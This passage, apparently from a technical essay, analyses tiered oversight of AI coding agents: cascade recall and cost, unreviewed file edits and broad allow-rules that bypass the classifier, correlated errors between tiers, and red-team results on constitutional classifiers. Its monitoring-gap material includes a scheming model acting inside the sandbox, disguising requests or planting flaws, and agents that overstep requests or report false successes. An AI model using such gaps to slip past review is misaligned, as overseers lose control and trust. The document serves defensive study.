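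McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, measured how much a stricter first tier would miss. They used probes, which are very small classifiers that read the internal activations of the AI model they monitor. A probe needs almost no extra compute because the model has already computed those activations. The team trained probes to recognize high-stakes conversations, such as those involving medical advice. With the threshold set so that 1% of low-stakes conversations raised a false alarm, the best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes ones. If it were the first tier of a system in which both tiers must flag a conversation, recall could not exceed 43%, however good the second tier was. The probe caught far more at false alarm rates of 20% to 40%, and McKenzie and colleagues concluded that it could serve as a first filter but not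 as a monitor on its own.

Designers of face detectors built the same preference into training. Ordinary training weights the two kinds of error equally, and lowering the threshold afterward only partly corrects this, because training has already selected features for the wrong goal. In *Fast and Robust Classification using Asymmetric AdaBoost and a Detector Cascade*, Viola and Jones penalized missed faces more heavily than false alarms throughout training. At a detection rate of 91%, this halved the number of false alarms from the finished detector.

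A leaky filter can be useful even when the judge behind it could review everything, because the judge then runs on far fewer actions. Auto mode's reasoning stage now catches 83% of the overeager actions, and the filter drops another 6.6%. Used alone, the reasoning stage would therefore have caught between 83% and about 90%, so the filter lowers recall by at most 6.6 percentage points. With the filter, the reasoning stage runs on less than a tenth of the actions. The reasoning stage's false alarm rate on all traffic is unknown, and the filter may remove few false alarms that reasoning would not have removed anyway. Viola and Jones similarly found that a ten-stage cascade was about as accurate as a single large classifier with the same number of features, and nearly ten times faster.

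How much a filter saves depends on the share of cases it settles. With a filter, each case costs one filter call plus, for the unsettled share, one judge call. This is cheaper than sending everything to the judge if

share settled by the filter > cost of a filter call ÷ cost of a judge call

*Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) states this condition and notes that a cascade can stop meeting it without anyone noticing. Auto mode's filter clears 91.5% of harmless actions on its own, so it saves money as long as it costs less than about nine-tenths as much as the reasoning stage. The reasoning stage also costs less than it might seem to, because the servers can reuse the processing they did for the filter on nearly all of the same input. If agents moved to work where the filter sent half of their actions to the reasoning stage, much of the saving would disappear,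 while the error rates might look unchanged.

### A cascade under attack

The most thoroughly attacked cascade on record guards a chatbot rather than an agent. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic screens conversations with Claude for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic started with an "exchange classifier", a single language model that reads each answer together with the question. It was harder to fool than the previous system but used 50% more compute.

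They then put a model that uses about a third as much compute in front of a newer version of this classifier, and set its threshold so that it flagged the vast majority of known attacks. About 10% of traffic went on to the second stage. If running the second stage on all traffic takes 1 unit of compute, the cascade uses about 0.33 units on the first stage and 0.1 on the second, so the first stage accounts for 77% of the total. Once the first stage has removed most of the traffic, further savings have to come mainly from that stage. The system used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier, but about a factor of three came from newer, more efficient models, leaving roughly a factor of two for the cascade.

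The final version replaced the first stage with a probe. Cunningham and colleagues ran this version for a month on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, without letting it block anything. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the full system would have refused 0.05% of all traffic, so fewer than 1 in 100 escalated conversations would have ended in a refusal.

Paid attackers also tested each version, trying to find one method that would extract answers to eight forbidden questions. A "high-risk vulnerability" was a method that worked on more than five of the eight, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

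| System | Relative cost | Share of traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Per thousand attack queries |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Previous system | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 0.0187 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 0.0089 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 0.0088 |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 0.0051 |

The final system clearly uses less than a fortieth of the compute that the exchange classifier does, but the ranking by robustness is much less certain. One discovery in 198,000 queries is compatible with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to about 0.028 per thousand, a range that includes the previous system's rate. Skilled attackers outside the paid program also broke the two-stage version with a method that worked across the questions, though they needed considerable effort and automated tools. The last column shows how many reusable holes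 people found per query made while looking for them, which is not a miss rate.

The final system departs slightly from the both-must-flag rule. For an escalated conversation, it adds 55% of the probe's score to 45% of the second classifier's score and refuses if the total is high enough. A high probe score can therefore cause a refusal that the second classifier alone would not have made. But a conversation that stays below the probe's threshold never reaches the second classifier, so the second stage still cannot correct the probe's misses.

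### Sending on only the uncertain cases

Google DeepMind uses a different rule in work on its Gemini models. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, set out to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their probe has two thresholds:

- If the probe's score is at or below the lower threshold, the system allows the request.
- If the score is at or above the upper threshold, the system flags the request at once.
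- If the score falls between the two, a language model decides.

Fanshawe and colleagues list the medical version of this rule as "believe the extreme". The formula for recall gains a term:

system recall = share of harmful cases flagged at once + share sent on × judge's recall on those

The false alarm rate has the same form as recall. In an invented example, the first tier immediately flags 40% of harmful actions and 0.1% of harmless ones, and sends another 50% of harmful actions and 8% of harmless ones to the judge. The judge catches 80% of the harmful actions it receives and wrongly denies 2% of the harmless ones. Recall is 40% + (50% × 80%) = 80%, and the false alarm rate is 0.1% + (8% × 2%) = 0.26%.

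Under a both-must-flag rule, the judge would also review the cases that the first tier was sure about. If it confirms 90% of the harmful ones and half of the harmless ones, recall drops to 76% and the false alarm rate to 0.21%. The choice between the rules depends on which tier makes worse mistakes on the most suspicious cases. With two thresholds, the judge can't release an obviously harmful action, but it also can't correct the first tier's most confident false alarms. Under both rules, the judge never sees the actions that the first tier clears.

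In the Gemini tests, combining the probe with the language model gave a lower error than either alone, while using the language model for about 8% of requests. A cheaper setting still beat Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. Kramár and colleagues counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a miss. Surprisingly, sending the language model more requests beyond the best point made the combination worse, though most of the differences between settings lie within wide error bars.

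That can happen because neither detector is better at everything. Flash missed 8.7% of attacks that used publicly known tricks, and the probe missed 2.4%. On attacks that another AI model had disguised, Flash missed 21% and the probe 42%. When the probe is confident, it is often more accurate than Flash, so sending those cases to Flash adds errors. The same reasoning explains a limit of the document-filtering systems in *Cascadeability and the Realization Gap* (2026), which also use two thresholds. They define the correct answer as the expensive model's output, so by that measure the cascade can never beat the expensive model.

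Trapeznikov, Saligrama and Castañón (2012), in *Multi-Stage Classifier Design*, show that a stage should pass a case on when its current chance of being wrong exceeds the cost of the next test plus the expected errors of later stages. They also show that the simpler rule of forwarding the cases nearest the borderline can perform badly, because a case that is uncertain for the first stage may be no clearer to the second, in which case the money spent on the second test is wasted.

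A design with two thresholds also needs a much better first tier. The tiered monitor in StepShield did badly because its text patterns could flag steps without review. Requiring both tiers to flag a step would at least have reduced the false alarms from such a poor first tier. Auto mode's filter and Codex's sandbox cannot fail this way, because neither can deny an action by itself.

### When the cheap detector is the better one

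So far the expensive tier has been at least roughly as good as the cheap one. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, found a task on which it was far worse. The task was to detect false successes, such as an agent telling a customer that it has issued a refund when the database shows none. Advani collected 9,876 customer-service runs by agents from eight model families. Of the 1,730 failures, 616 were false successes.

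The detector counts words and short phrases and feeds the counts to a standard statistical classifier. The whole process takes about a millisecond. The judges were five language models, each tried with several prompts. When each method flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs, the detector found 72% of the false successes and the best judge found 13%.

The two methods are hard to compare directly because they were tested at different base rates. The reported figures imply that about 7% of the detector's test runs were false successes, compared with nearly half of the judge's. This difference explains why the judge has higher precision than the detector, 58% against 50%, even though it finds few of the false successes. At a base rate of 7%, the judge's precision would be about 10%.

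Error rates are the fairer basis for comparison, and the detector still does much better on them. It caught 72% and wrongly flagged about 5% of the genuine successes, a likelihood ratio of roughly 13. The judge caught 13% and wrongly flagged about 8%, a likelihood ratio of roughly 1.5.

The judges failed because they believed what the agent told them. A confident closing message made a run look finished, whether or not the agent had done anything. Giving the judges the full task specification didn't help. In a second set of runs, by coding agents that left no closing message, the judges seemed to treat long sequences of actions as a sign of success, and they did little better than chance.

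There are good reasons not to replace every judge with a word counter. The judges tested were all models from 2025 or earlier. The detector had learned from labeled examples of this one failure, and it lost much of its accuracy when Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse. It recovered most of that loss with 50 to 100 labeled examples of each kind from the new area, but nobody has that many for some failures, such as an agent wiping a production database. Rewriting honest admissions of failure in a confident style changed the verdicts of both detectors and judges in 20% to 25% of cases.

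Still, the result is evidence against assuming that the slower tier is more accurate. A system that flags a run only when both tiers flag it can't have higher recall than either tier alone on the same cases. At the study's thresholds, giving Advani's judge the final say over the detector's alarms would discard most of the correct ones. Averaging the two scores worked better. With three-quarters of the weight on the detector, the average ranked runs slightly more accurately than the detector alone.

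### Which tier goes first

If both tiers must flag an action and their verdicts don't depend on the order, the order affects the cost but not the errors, because the same actions fail both tests either way. Let tier A cost a per action and clear a share s of all actions, and let tier B cost b and clear a share t. Running A first costs a + (1 − s) × b per action, and running B first costs b + (1 − t) × a. A should therefore go first if a ÷ s is less than b ÷ t, which means that A costs less per action it clears.

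Suppose a filter uses 1 unit of compute and clears 91% of actions, while a reasoning judge uses 5 units and clears 99%. Running the filter first uses an average of 1.45 units per action, compared with 5.01 for running the judge first. Both orders deny the same actions.

Medicine follows a similar order. In HIV testing, according to *Time for a diagnostic sea-change*, a highly sensitive test usually comes first, and a highly specific one then confirms the positives. Only a few people need the second test, so it can be slow and expensive.

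There is little evidence on order for AI judges that review an agent's steps before they run, but it points the same way. *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (2026) simulated judges that read a short stretch of the agent's activity first and a longer stretch only when unsure. In all six settings, the best design began with the short read. But adding the longer read clearly improved on a short read alone in only two settings, even though the simulation chose its thresholds on the test data, which inflates the measured performance.

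With two thresholds, the order of the tiers affects the verdicts as well as the cost, because the first tier's verdict is final whenever its score is extreme. The cheap tier can go first only if its extreme scores are reliable, which a developer has to measure separately from its average accuracy.

A person who reviews denials adds another tier, and an action stays blocked only if the reviewer also flags it. In the example with a million actions, the reviewer would see about 4,800 denials, 830 of them correct. A careful reviewer could release nearly all of the 4,000 or so harmless actions, but a hurried one would also release some of the 830 harmful ones. Neither would see the 170 harmful actions that had already run.

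## Harm that never reaches the judge

The misses counted so far were actions that auto mode's classifier had read. Many other actions run without review because they stay inside Codex's sandbox or Claude Code's rules allow them, and some of those do harm. Coverage is the share of harmful actions that the first tier sends to the judge.

### Coverage as a ceiling

The rule for two tiers in sequence applies here as well, with coverage in the place of the first tier's recall:

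system recall = coverage × judge's recall on the harmful actions it receives

Suppose coverage is 60% and the judge catches 90% of the harmful actions it receives. The system then catches 54% of all harmful actions. A perfect judge would raise that to only 60%. Full coverage would raise it to 90%, provided the judge did as well on the newly escalated actions as on the others. In general, system recall is coverage multiplied by the judge's recall, so raising the lower one to 100% improves it more.

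The expected number of harmful actions that run, out of N actions in total, is:

harmful actions let through = N × base rate × (1 − coverage × judge's recall)

With a million actions, a base rate of 1 in 1,000 and the figures above, the system misses 1,000 × 0.46 = 460 harmful actions. The judge approves 60 of these and never sees the other 400, so a company that studied only its judge's mistakes would examine 13% of the missed harmful actions.

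Published tests mostly measure the judge's decisions. Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions. It also denied 99.3% of synthetic prompt injection cases in three attack categories, or 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included. Every case in these tests is sent to the judge, so the rates don't account for harmful actions that would never reach it.

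The real coverage can't be calculated from OpenAI's snapshot of 10,000 actions either. The judge reviewed 7.2% of all actions, but coverage is the share of harmful actions that reach the judge. If harm were as common inside the sandbox as outside it, coverage would also be 7.2%, and a judge with 90.3% recall would give a system recall of 6.5%. If nothing inside the sandbox were harmful, coverage would be 100%. In the invented breakdown of those totals, 3 of 4 harmful actions reached the judge, so coverage was 75%.

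### Damage on the permitted side

A permission boundary misses harm to things that lie inside it. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of "make clean && make", a standard command for rebuilding a program from scratch. A file in the project determines what "clean" deletes, so the same command can remove old build output in one project and delete the source code and version history in another. Codex's default sandbox would protect the version history, but the command could delete the source code without review. Wu and colleagues left Codex out of their comparison of several approval systems because most of the harms in their tests would never reach its reviewer.

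An agent may also be able to get the same result by a permitted route. If it can't find the tool for canceling a job, it might edit the file that lists the jobs, and auto mode lets edits to project files run without review. Later checks can catch part of this harm. According to Anthropic, if the agent writes a harmful script, the classifier evaluates the script's contents when it reviews the command to run it. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains that the classifier also blocks, by default, commits and pushes that would leak secrets when an automated pipeline runs the new code. But these checks don't help when the edit itself does the damage, because the harm then needs no second, reviewed step.

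Sometimes the judge sees an action without the evidence that it is harmful. Wu and colleagues built 102 tasks in which the user asks the agent to run a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each task has a twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. Auto mode's classifier reads the command but can't see what the tool does. With auto mode on, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm.

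Wu and colleagues then replaced the classifier with their own system, Caper, which runs each command in an isolated container, shows a judge what changed, and restores the earlier state if the judge objects. Harm fell to 6.9%, and Caper blocked only 2.0% of the harmless twins. The researchers designed these tasks to expose this weakness, so the difference in ordinary work is probably much smaller. On a broader benchmark, Caper reduced harm from 14.8% of tasks to 10.0%. Still, treating every command the classifier reads as covered overstates how much harm it has a chance to catch.

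### Rules that exempt commands

Users can also exempt commands from review with allow-rules. Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's terminal version had written one for shell commands. It found that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed general interpreters such as Python or Node. An interpreter runs whatever program the agent gives it, and that program can delete files or start other commands, so allowing an interpreter is nearly equivalent in practice to allowing any shell command.

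If both percentages refer to all active users, almost everyone who had written a rule had written a very broad one. Anthropic's wording could also mean percentages of the people who had written rules, which would halve both figures. Either way, the practice was spreading, by about five percentage points every five weeks. 25% of interactive sessions also started with permission checks switched off entirely.

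Trębacz and colleagues found the same habit at OpenAI, where "a sizable minority" of users let Codex run every command beginning with "python" outside the sandbox. One settings file always allowed Codex to launch another copy of itself with the sandbox and approvals disabled.

Such rules are an understandable response to constant prompts, but they reduce coverage in a tiered system. Agents often write short Python programs, so such a rule can cover a harmful action even when the agent isn't trying to evade monitoring. If coverage is 90% and a new rule exempts half of the harmful actions that used to reach the judge, coverage drops to 45%. The judge's error rates may not change, so a test of the judge would not reveal the loss.

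This is why auto mode suspends broad allow-rules. It also suspends rules that allow commands to run a package manager's scripts or let the agent start helper agents. The user's settings file doesn't change, and the rules apply again when the user leaves auto mode. Anthropic concedes that any list of dangerous rules will be incomplete. Before version 2.1.236, for example, Claude Code did not suspend allow-rules for the Monitor tool, which also runs shell commands, so a rule allowing the whole tool let those commands skip the classifier.

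Narrow rules stay in force, such as one that allows "npm test", the usual command for running a JavaScript project's tests. But the agent can normally rewrite the tests without review, and the rule then lets it run whatever they contain. OpenAI also recommends precise rules, such as one for "cargo test", and warns that broad ones "often erase the very boundary Auto-review is meant to guard". A precise rule for a test command still leaves the same gap in Codex, where a command exempted by such a rule can run outside the sandbox.

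OpenAI also advises users with too many reviews to adjust the sandbox first, for instance by letting the agent write to another folder it often needs. This reduces reviews because the judge sees fewer of the agent's actions. It is worth doing only if losing anything in that folder would do little harm.

### AmPermBench

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) give the fullest public measurement of coverage in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. In April they tested auto mode on AmPermBench, a set of 128 deliberately ambiguous requests. The requests cover four routine tasks: deleting old code branches, canceling jobs on a computing cluster, restarting unhealthy services and clearing out stored files. Each task has 32 wordings, which vary in how explicit the instruction is, how many items it could match, and whether it concerns a low-risk or high-risk system.

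For every request, a fixed rule determines which items the agent may touch. "Cancel my stale job for ticket 4812" authorizes only one job, although several others have similar names. The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, worked in isolated containers with simulated tools and attempted 253 state-changing actions. Claude Opus labeled each action safe or unsafe by comparing it with the list of authorized items. A person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 44.

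| Route | Unsafe actions | Unsafe and blocked | Safe actions | Safe but blocked |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| File edits, not reviewed | 51 | 0 | 42 | 0 |
| Reviewed by the classifier | 91 | 27 | 69 | 22 |
| All actions | 142 | 27 | 111 | 22 |

The classifier did not judge the 93 file edits, which made up 36.8% of all actions. It judged 91 of the 142 unsafe actions (64% coverage) and blocked 27 of those 91 (30%). Multiplying the two rates gives a system recall of 19%. The classifier missed 70.3% of the unsafe actions it judged, and the whole system missed 81.0% of all unsafe actions (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%).

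By the formula, the classifier's misses lowered recall more than the unreviewed file edits did, although Ji and colleagues call the edits their most consequential finding. A perfect classifier would have raised recall from 19% to 64% even with the edits unreviewed. Reviewing every edit would have raised it to only 30% if the classifier had done no better on the edits than on what it already reviewed.

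The classifier's false alarm rate was 31.9%, slightly higher than its recall. Its likelihood ratio was therefore about 0.9, so a denial on these tasks was no evidence that the action was unsafe. Retries explain some of the false alarms. When auto mode blocked an authorized restart of several services, the agent often tried them again one by one, and each new denial counted as another false alarm. Restarts account for 13 of the 22 false alarms.

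The coverage figure also depends heavily on one of the four jobs, clearing out stored files, which produced 49 of the 51 unsafe edits. Coverage was 42% on that job and 97% on the other three combined. The agent often couldn't find the command-line tool it expected, so it edited a project file that listed the stored objects. In the simulation, that list stands in for the storage service, but editing a local list would not normally delete anything from a real storage service. The finding applies better to projects whose files control something, such as those that define servers or data pipelines.

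Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their results with the 17% miss rate that Anthropic measured on real overeager actions. They attribute the difference to the workload rather than to a flaw in Anthropic's measurement, because AmPermBench places permitted and forbidden targets side by side to make authorization hard to judge. They also warn against extrapolating their figures to production traffic. More than half of the test actions were unsafe, unlike in ordinary use, and each request ran only once with a single model. The study does show that auto mode's miss rate can be several times higher on vague requests, and that part of the increase can come from actions the classifier never checks.

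### Tests of newer versions

Nobody appears to have repeated AmPermBench on a newer version of auto mode. In July, much of the same team published a larger benchmark in *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), with 2,208 requests based on 69 tasks. They ran Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode with confirmation of individual actions switched off. Depending on the agent and model, the agent touched the wrong target or went further than the request allowed in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which it acted. This confirms that vague requests often lead agents to overstep, but the study didn't measure how many of those actions a judge would have received or stopped.

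In October, Wu and colleagues ran a recent version of auto mode on 682 tasks from the SABER benchmark, with GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent. In each task, an ordinary development request leads to harm if the agent carries it out carelessly. Harm occurred in 14.8% of tasks with auto mode and in 19.7% without any approval step, a reduction of about a quarter, but the runs without approval also used a different agent program. The classifier was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna rather than a Claude model, so the result can't show whether Anthropic's own classifier has improved since April.

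According to Anthropic's current documentation, Claude Code now sends changes to a short list of protected files and folders to the classifier, even when a user's rule would allow them. It does the same with commands that delete critical locations such as the home folder. Other edits in the working directory still skip the classifier, so the gap that AmPermBench exposed remains part of the design.

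### Weighting coverage by harm

Simple coverage treats the loss of a scratch file like the loss of a production database. Designers build the first tier so that unreviewed actions can do little damage, and a measure that ignores severity gives them no credit for that. Severity-weighted coverage does:

severity-weighted coverage = total severity of harmful actions sent to the judge ÷ total severity of all harmful actions

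Suppose 60 of 100 harmful actions reach the judge, each with a severity of 20, and the other 40 have a severity of 1 each. Coverage is 60% by count but 97% by severity (1,200 of 1,240). If the judge catches 90% of the harmful actions it receives, the remaining harm is 120 from its misses and 40 from unreviewed actions. Improving the judge would therefore prevent more harm than reviewing everything.

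A single event can change the result. If one of the 40 unreviewed actions destroys the only copy of a dataset and has a severity of 500, weighted coverage falls from 97% to 69%. An organization that has not yet had such a loss could easily overestimate its coverage.

A well-configured sandbox justifies low weights for many actions. With Codex's default settings, an unreviewed command can't send private data to a public site, delete a branch on a shared server or erase committed work from the version history. In auto mode, version control limits the damage from project edits.

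Version control helps less with files that nobody has committed, or with data stored in the project folder. In one of Wu and colleagues' tests, a command meant to update a database also dropped three of its tables. Ji and colleagues object in the AmPermBench paper that users may not inspect the changes at all when an agent works unattended. An edit to a deployment file may cause no damage until someone deploys it, and by then the harm is no longer confined to the folder.

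In *Ajar*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) weighted unneeded tool calls by severity. For 97 ordinary tasks involving banking, travel, chat and office tools, they generated tool calls the task did not need and recorded which ones each permission system would allow. An unneeded call got a weight of 1 if it only read or drafted something, 3 if it was reversible but affected a third party, 9 if it was irreversible but affected only the user, and 27 if it was irreversible and involved a third party or money.

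Auto mode, with Sonnet 5 as the classifier, allowed 54% of the unneeded calls by count but 30% when weighted by severity, so it was stricter about the more damaging ones. Other weights that increased with severity gave results between 28% and 40%. The four other systems in the study allowed only about 8% to 13% by weight. Many unneeded calls are harmless, such as checking an account balance. Because the tasks did not involve editing code, the figures provide little evidence about auto mode's largest unreviewed route.

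Anthropic has graded whole sessions by severity, which can capture harm by any route. On its scale, 0 is a fully reversible action in the local workspace, 7 is damage comparable to deleting rows from a production database, and 10 is irreversible harm to an entire company. Among sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged, 2.4% of those in auto mode and 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a harmful action at level 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested.

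This suggests that unreviewed edits do not cancel out the classifier's benefit. But the evidence is limited because users chose their own mode, and the pipeline may have flagged different kinds of session in each mode. The figures also do not measure coverage, which would require auditing a sample of the unreviewed actions.

Severity weights help least when a model hides its intent. Coverage measured on overeager actions and honest mistakes reflects the routes agents take for ordinary reasons, but a scheming model could look for a route that avoids review. Trębacz and colleagues warn that it could act inside the sandbox, which lowers coverage in the formula, or make its request look benign, which lowers the judge's recall. They recommend additional safeguards, including monitoring the model's written reasoning. A sandbox still limits what such a model can do directly, but the model could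 plant a security flaw in the project's code without special permission, and the flaw's severity would depend on where the developers later run that code.

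## How selection changes the cases the judge sees

Harm is more common among the actions that reach the judge than among all the agent's actions, because a useful first tier escalates a larger share of harmful actions than of harmless ones. The harmless actions that reach the judge also look more harmful than harmless actions usually do, because the first tier has already let most of the plainly safe ones run.

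The increase in the share of harmful actions is easy to calculate, since the first tier multiplies the odds of harm by its own likelihood ratio. Auto mode's filter, for example, would raise the share from 0.1% to about 1.1%. The first tier also changes which harmless actions reach the judge. This effect is easier to overlook, and it raises the judge's false alarm rate, which people tend to treat as a fixed property of the judge.

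### Easy and hard harmless actions

Suppose that 95% of harmless actions are easy, such as running a code formatter. The other 5% are hard because they resemble harmful ones, such as a force push that the user really did request. The first tier escalates 4% of the easy actions and 90% of the hard ones. The judge wrongly denies 0.1% of the easy actions it reviews and 6% of the hard ones. For 100,000 harmless actions, these invented rates give:

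| | Easy | Hard | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmless actions | 95,000 | 5,000 | 100,000 |
| Escalated by the first tier | 3,800 | 4,500 | 8,300 |
| Denied if the judge reviewed everything | 95 | 300 | 395 |
| Escalated, then denied | 4 | 270 | 274 |

Hard actions make up 5% of the harmless traffic but 54% of the harmless actions the judge receives. The judge's false alarm rate would be 0.4% if it reviewed everything, but it is 3.3% on the escalated actions. The whole difference comes from the case mix (the proportion of easy and hard cases), because the judge's false alarm rate on each kind of action is the same as before.

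A developer who tested each tier separately on ordinary harmless traffic would measure false alarm rates of 8.3% for the first tier and 0.4% for the judge. Multiplying those rates predicts 33 false alarms per 100,000 actions, but the system raises 274, about eight times as many. Multiplying gives the right answer if the judge's rate is measured on the actions it receives from the first tier. That rate is 3.3%, and 8.3% × 3.3% gives 274 per 100,000.

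The same mistake overstates precision, the share of denials that are correct. Suppose the agent also takes 100 harmful actions, of which the first tier escalates 90 and the judge denies 72. Precision would be 69% with the mistaken estimate of 33 false alarms, but it is 21% with the actual 274.

The first tier here clears 92% of the harmless traffic but prevents only 31% of the false alarms the judge would have raised on its own, because the judge would have approved most of the cleared traffic anyway. A filter like this saves a lot of computing but does much less to reduce mistaken denials for users.

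Selection affects recall less than it affects false alarms, and the effect is favorable. Suppose 70% of harmful actions are blatant and 30% are subtle. The first tier escalates 99% of the blatant ones and 60% of the subtle ones, and the judge catches 95% of the blatant ones it sees and 50% of the subtle ones. Tested separately on all harmful actions, the tiers have recalls of 87% and 82%, which multiply to 71%. The system's actual recall is 75%, because blatant actions tend to set off both tiers. The gain is small because both recalls are already high, whereas a false alarm rate close to zero can easily become several times larger.

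Anthropic ran both stages of auto mode on the same traffic, which avoided the mistake of multiplying their separate false-alarm rates. Together, the stages denied 0.4% of harmless actions, so the reasoning stage would wrongly deny at least 0.4% if it reviewed everything. If its rate were exactly 0.4%, multiplying that by the filter's 8.5% would have predicted a combined rate of about 0.03%, a twelfth of the measured one.

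### Why the tiers' errors are correlated

In the example, the two tiers' errors are correlated across all harmless traffic because hard actions tend to cause errors in both tiers. Among hard actions alone, the judge is just as likely to deny an action the first tier escalated as one it cleared, and the same is true among easy actions. Medical statisticians call this kind of correlation conditional dependence, meaning that two tests' results are related even among only healthy people or only ill people.

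*Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for an infection in sheep, handles dependence by adding a covariance to the product of the two rates. For false alarms:

system false alarm rate = first tier's rate × judge's rate + covariance

Both rates on the right refer to all harmless traffic. When cases are either easy or hard, and the tiers err independently within each group, the covariance is:

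covariance = share easy × share hard × first tier's gap × judge's gap

A tier's gap is its false alarm rate on hard actions minus its rate on easy ones. In the example, multiplying the shares of easy and hard actions by the two tiers' gaps gives a covariance of 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.86 × 0.059, or 0.24%. The product of the two tiers' overall false alarm rates is only 0.03%, so the covariance accounts for almost nine-tenths of the false alarms.

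If either tier treats easy and hard actions alike, its gap is zero and the separate rates can be multiplied. A sandbox may come closer to this than a suspicion filter, because a sandbox escalates easy cases, such as a request for Google's home page, along with doubtful ones. OpenAI's judge denied 7 of the 720 actions it reviewed, so it wrongly denied at most about 1% of the harmless ones. Auto mode's reasoning stage wrongly denied 4.7% of the harmless actions it received. The difference fits the theory, but the two companies also have different judges, policies and users.

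The correlation coefficient is a poor warning sign here. In the example it is only 0.14, which most people would call weak, yet there are eight times as many false alarms as predicted. The judge's false alarms are so rare that the coefficient could not exceed 0.21 even if the first tier had also flagged every one of those actions. Fanshawe and colleagues likewise note that the error rates of two tests limit how strongly their results can be related.

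In those researchers' bowel cancer data, the results of the two stool tests had a correlation of 0.48 among cancer-free patients. Both were the same kind of test on the same people, so whatever caused a false positive on the first was often still present for the second.

Designers often assume that errors are independent because nobody has measured whether they are. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* explains that this assumption keeps the mathematics simple and fits the data test makers publish, which seldom include how one test's errors relate to another's.

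*Understanding the effects of conditional dependence in research studies* (2016) simulated a hidden factor that affects two imperfect tests. Ignoring the resulting dependence between the tests usually biased the estimates only slightly, even when the factor's effect was moderate. The strongest dependence came from a factor with two values and a very large effect on both tests. Difficulty is such a factor in the example, since the first tier escalates hard actions 22 times as often as easy ones and the judge denies them 60 times as often.

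In the extreme case, two tiers fail on exactly the same inputs, as two prompts to one model might. If each prompt wrongly flags 5% of harmless actions and their errors are independent, both will flag 0.25% of harmless actions. When the prompts fail on the same inputs, that figure is 5%, so the second call corrects none of the first call's errors.

*Agentic Security* uses a number, ρ, to measure how often the judge merely behaves like the first tier, from never (independence) to always (complete agreement). In a simple version of this model, the judge copies the first tier's verdict on a share ρ of flagged cases, and the judge's benefit shrinks quickly as ρ rises. With the paper's example rates, precision is 57% if the judge is independent, 42% if it copies a tenth of the verdicts, 19% if it copies 60%, and 14% if it copies them all, the same as with the first tier alone.

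The paper recommends a judge from a different provider, a judge that reads different evidence, or a fixed rule that checks something the first model can't fake. Changing the model removes errors specific to one model, but it may do little to remove errors that come from the cases themselves. A force push looks alarming to almost any model that reads only the command, even when the push was requested.

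### Spectrum effects

Doctors have known since the 1970s that a test's error rates depend on who takes it. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) explain why with a simulation in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*. In the simulation, each person has a true value of some quantity, such as blood sugar, and counts as ill if that value is above a fixed cutoff. The test measures the value with some error. People far from the cutoff almost always get the right result, so most errors occur among borderline people, and the error rates depend on how many of the people tested are borderline.

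When the simulated population's average moved and the disease became more or less common, the likelihood ratio changed by a factor of ten. Recall and specificity (the share of healthy people the test clears) varied by about 30%.

A family doctor creates a similar shift by testing mainly people with symptoms. The healthy people in that group resemble the ill more than healthy people in general do, so the test raises more false alarms among them. The test's recall also tends to be higher in this group. Usher-Smith and colleagues call this the referral filter, and a first tier that escalates suspicious actions has much the same effect.

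Look-alike conditions also cause false alarms. For instance, one blood marker for heart failure can be high in people with kidney failure. *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test* adds that a test's recall depends on how severe the disease is in the people tested, although researchers report this effect less often than changes in the false alarm rate.

The effect isn't universal. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses, about a third of which showed a statistically significant link between disease prevalence and test accuracy. In the pooled results, specificity fell by 0.1% to 0.5% for each percentage point rise in prevalence. Some individual differences were much larger. For example, an exercise test for heart disease had a likelihood ratio of 17.0 in people with lower blood pressure and 3.8 in people with higher blood pressure.

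AI classifiers show the same pattern. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which introduced Anthropic's filters against weapons-related requests, tested one version on several kinds of harmless chemistry. The classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, and 26% of those in GPQA, a test written for experts. Larger classifiers with the same resistance to attacks generally had lower false alarm rates. The researchers concluded that the smaller models didn't know enough chemistry to tell advanced science from dangerous science.

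On a random sample of 5,000 conversations from Claude's website, these classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. On 1,000 chemistry conversations from another collection, they blocked an additional 3.4%. If a first tier had forwarded only conversations about chemistry, the classifiers' false alarm rate could have been about nine times the rate on ordinary traffic. The comparison is rough because the conversations came from different sources and the researchers had used the second collection to help set the thresholds. The gap can be wider for coding agents. Auto mode wrongly denied 0.4% of harmless actions in Anthropic's traffic, while its classifier wrongly denied 31.9% of the harmless actions it judged in AmPermBench.

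### Correcting for a new base rate

Some judges report a probability of harm instead of a plain yes or no. That probability reflects the base rate in the data used to calibrate it. If the base rate changes, Bayes' rule gives a correction:

corrected odds of harm = reported odds × (new base-rate odds ÷ old base-rate odds)

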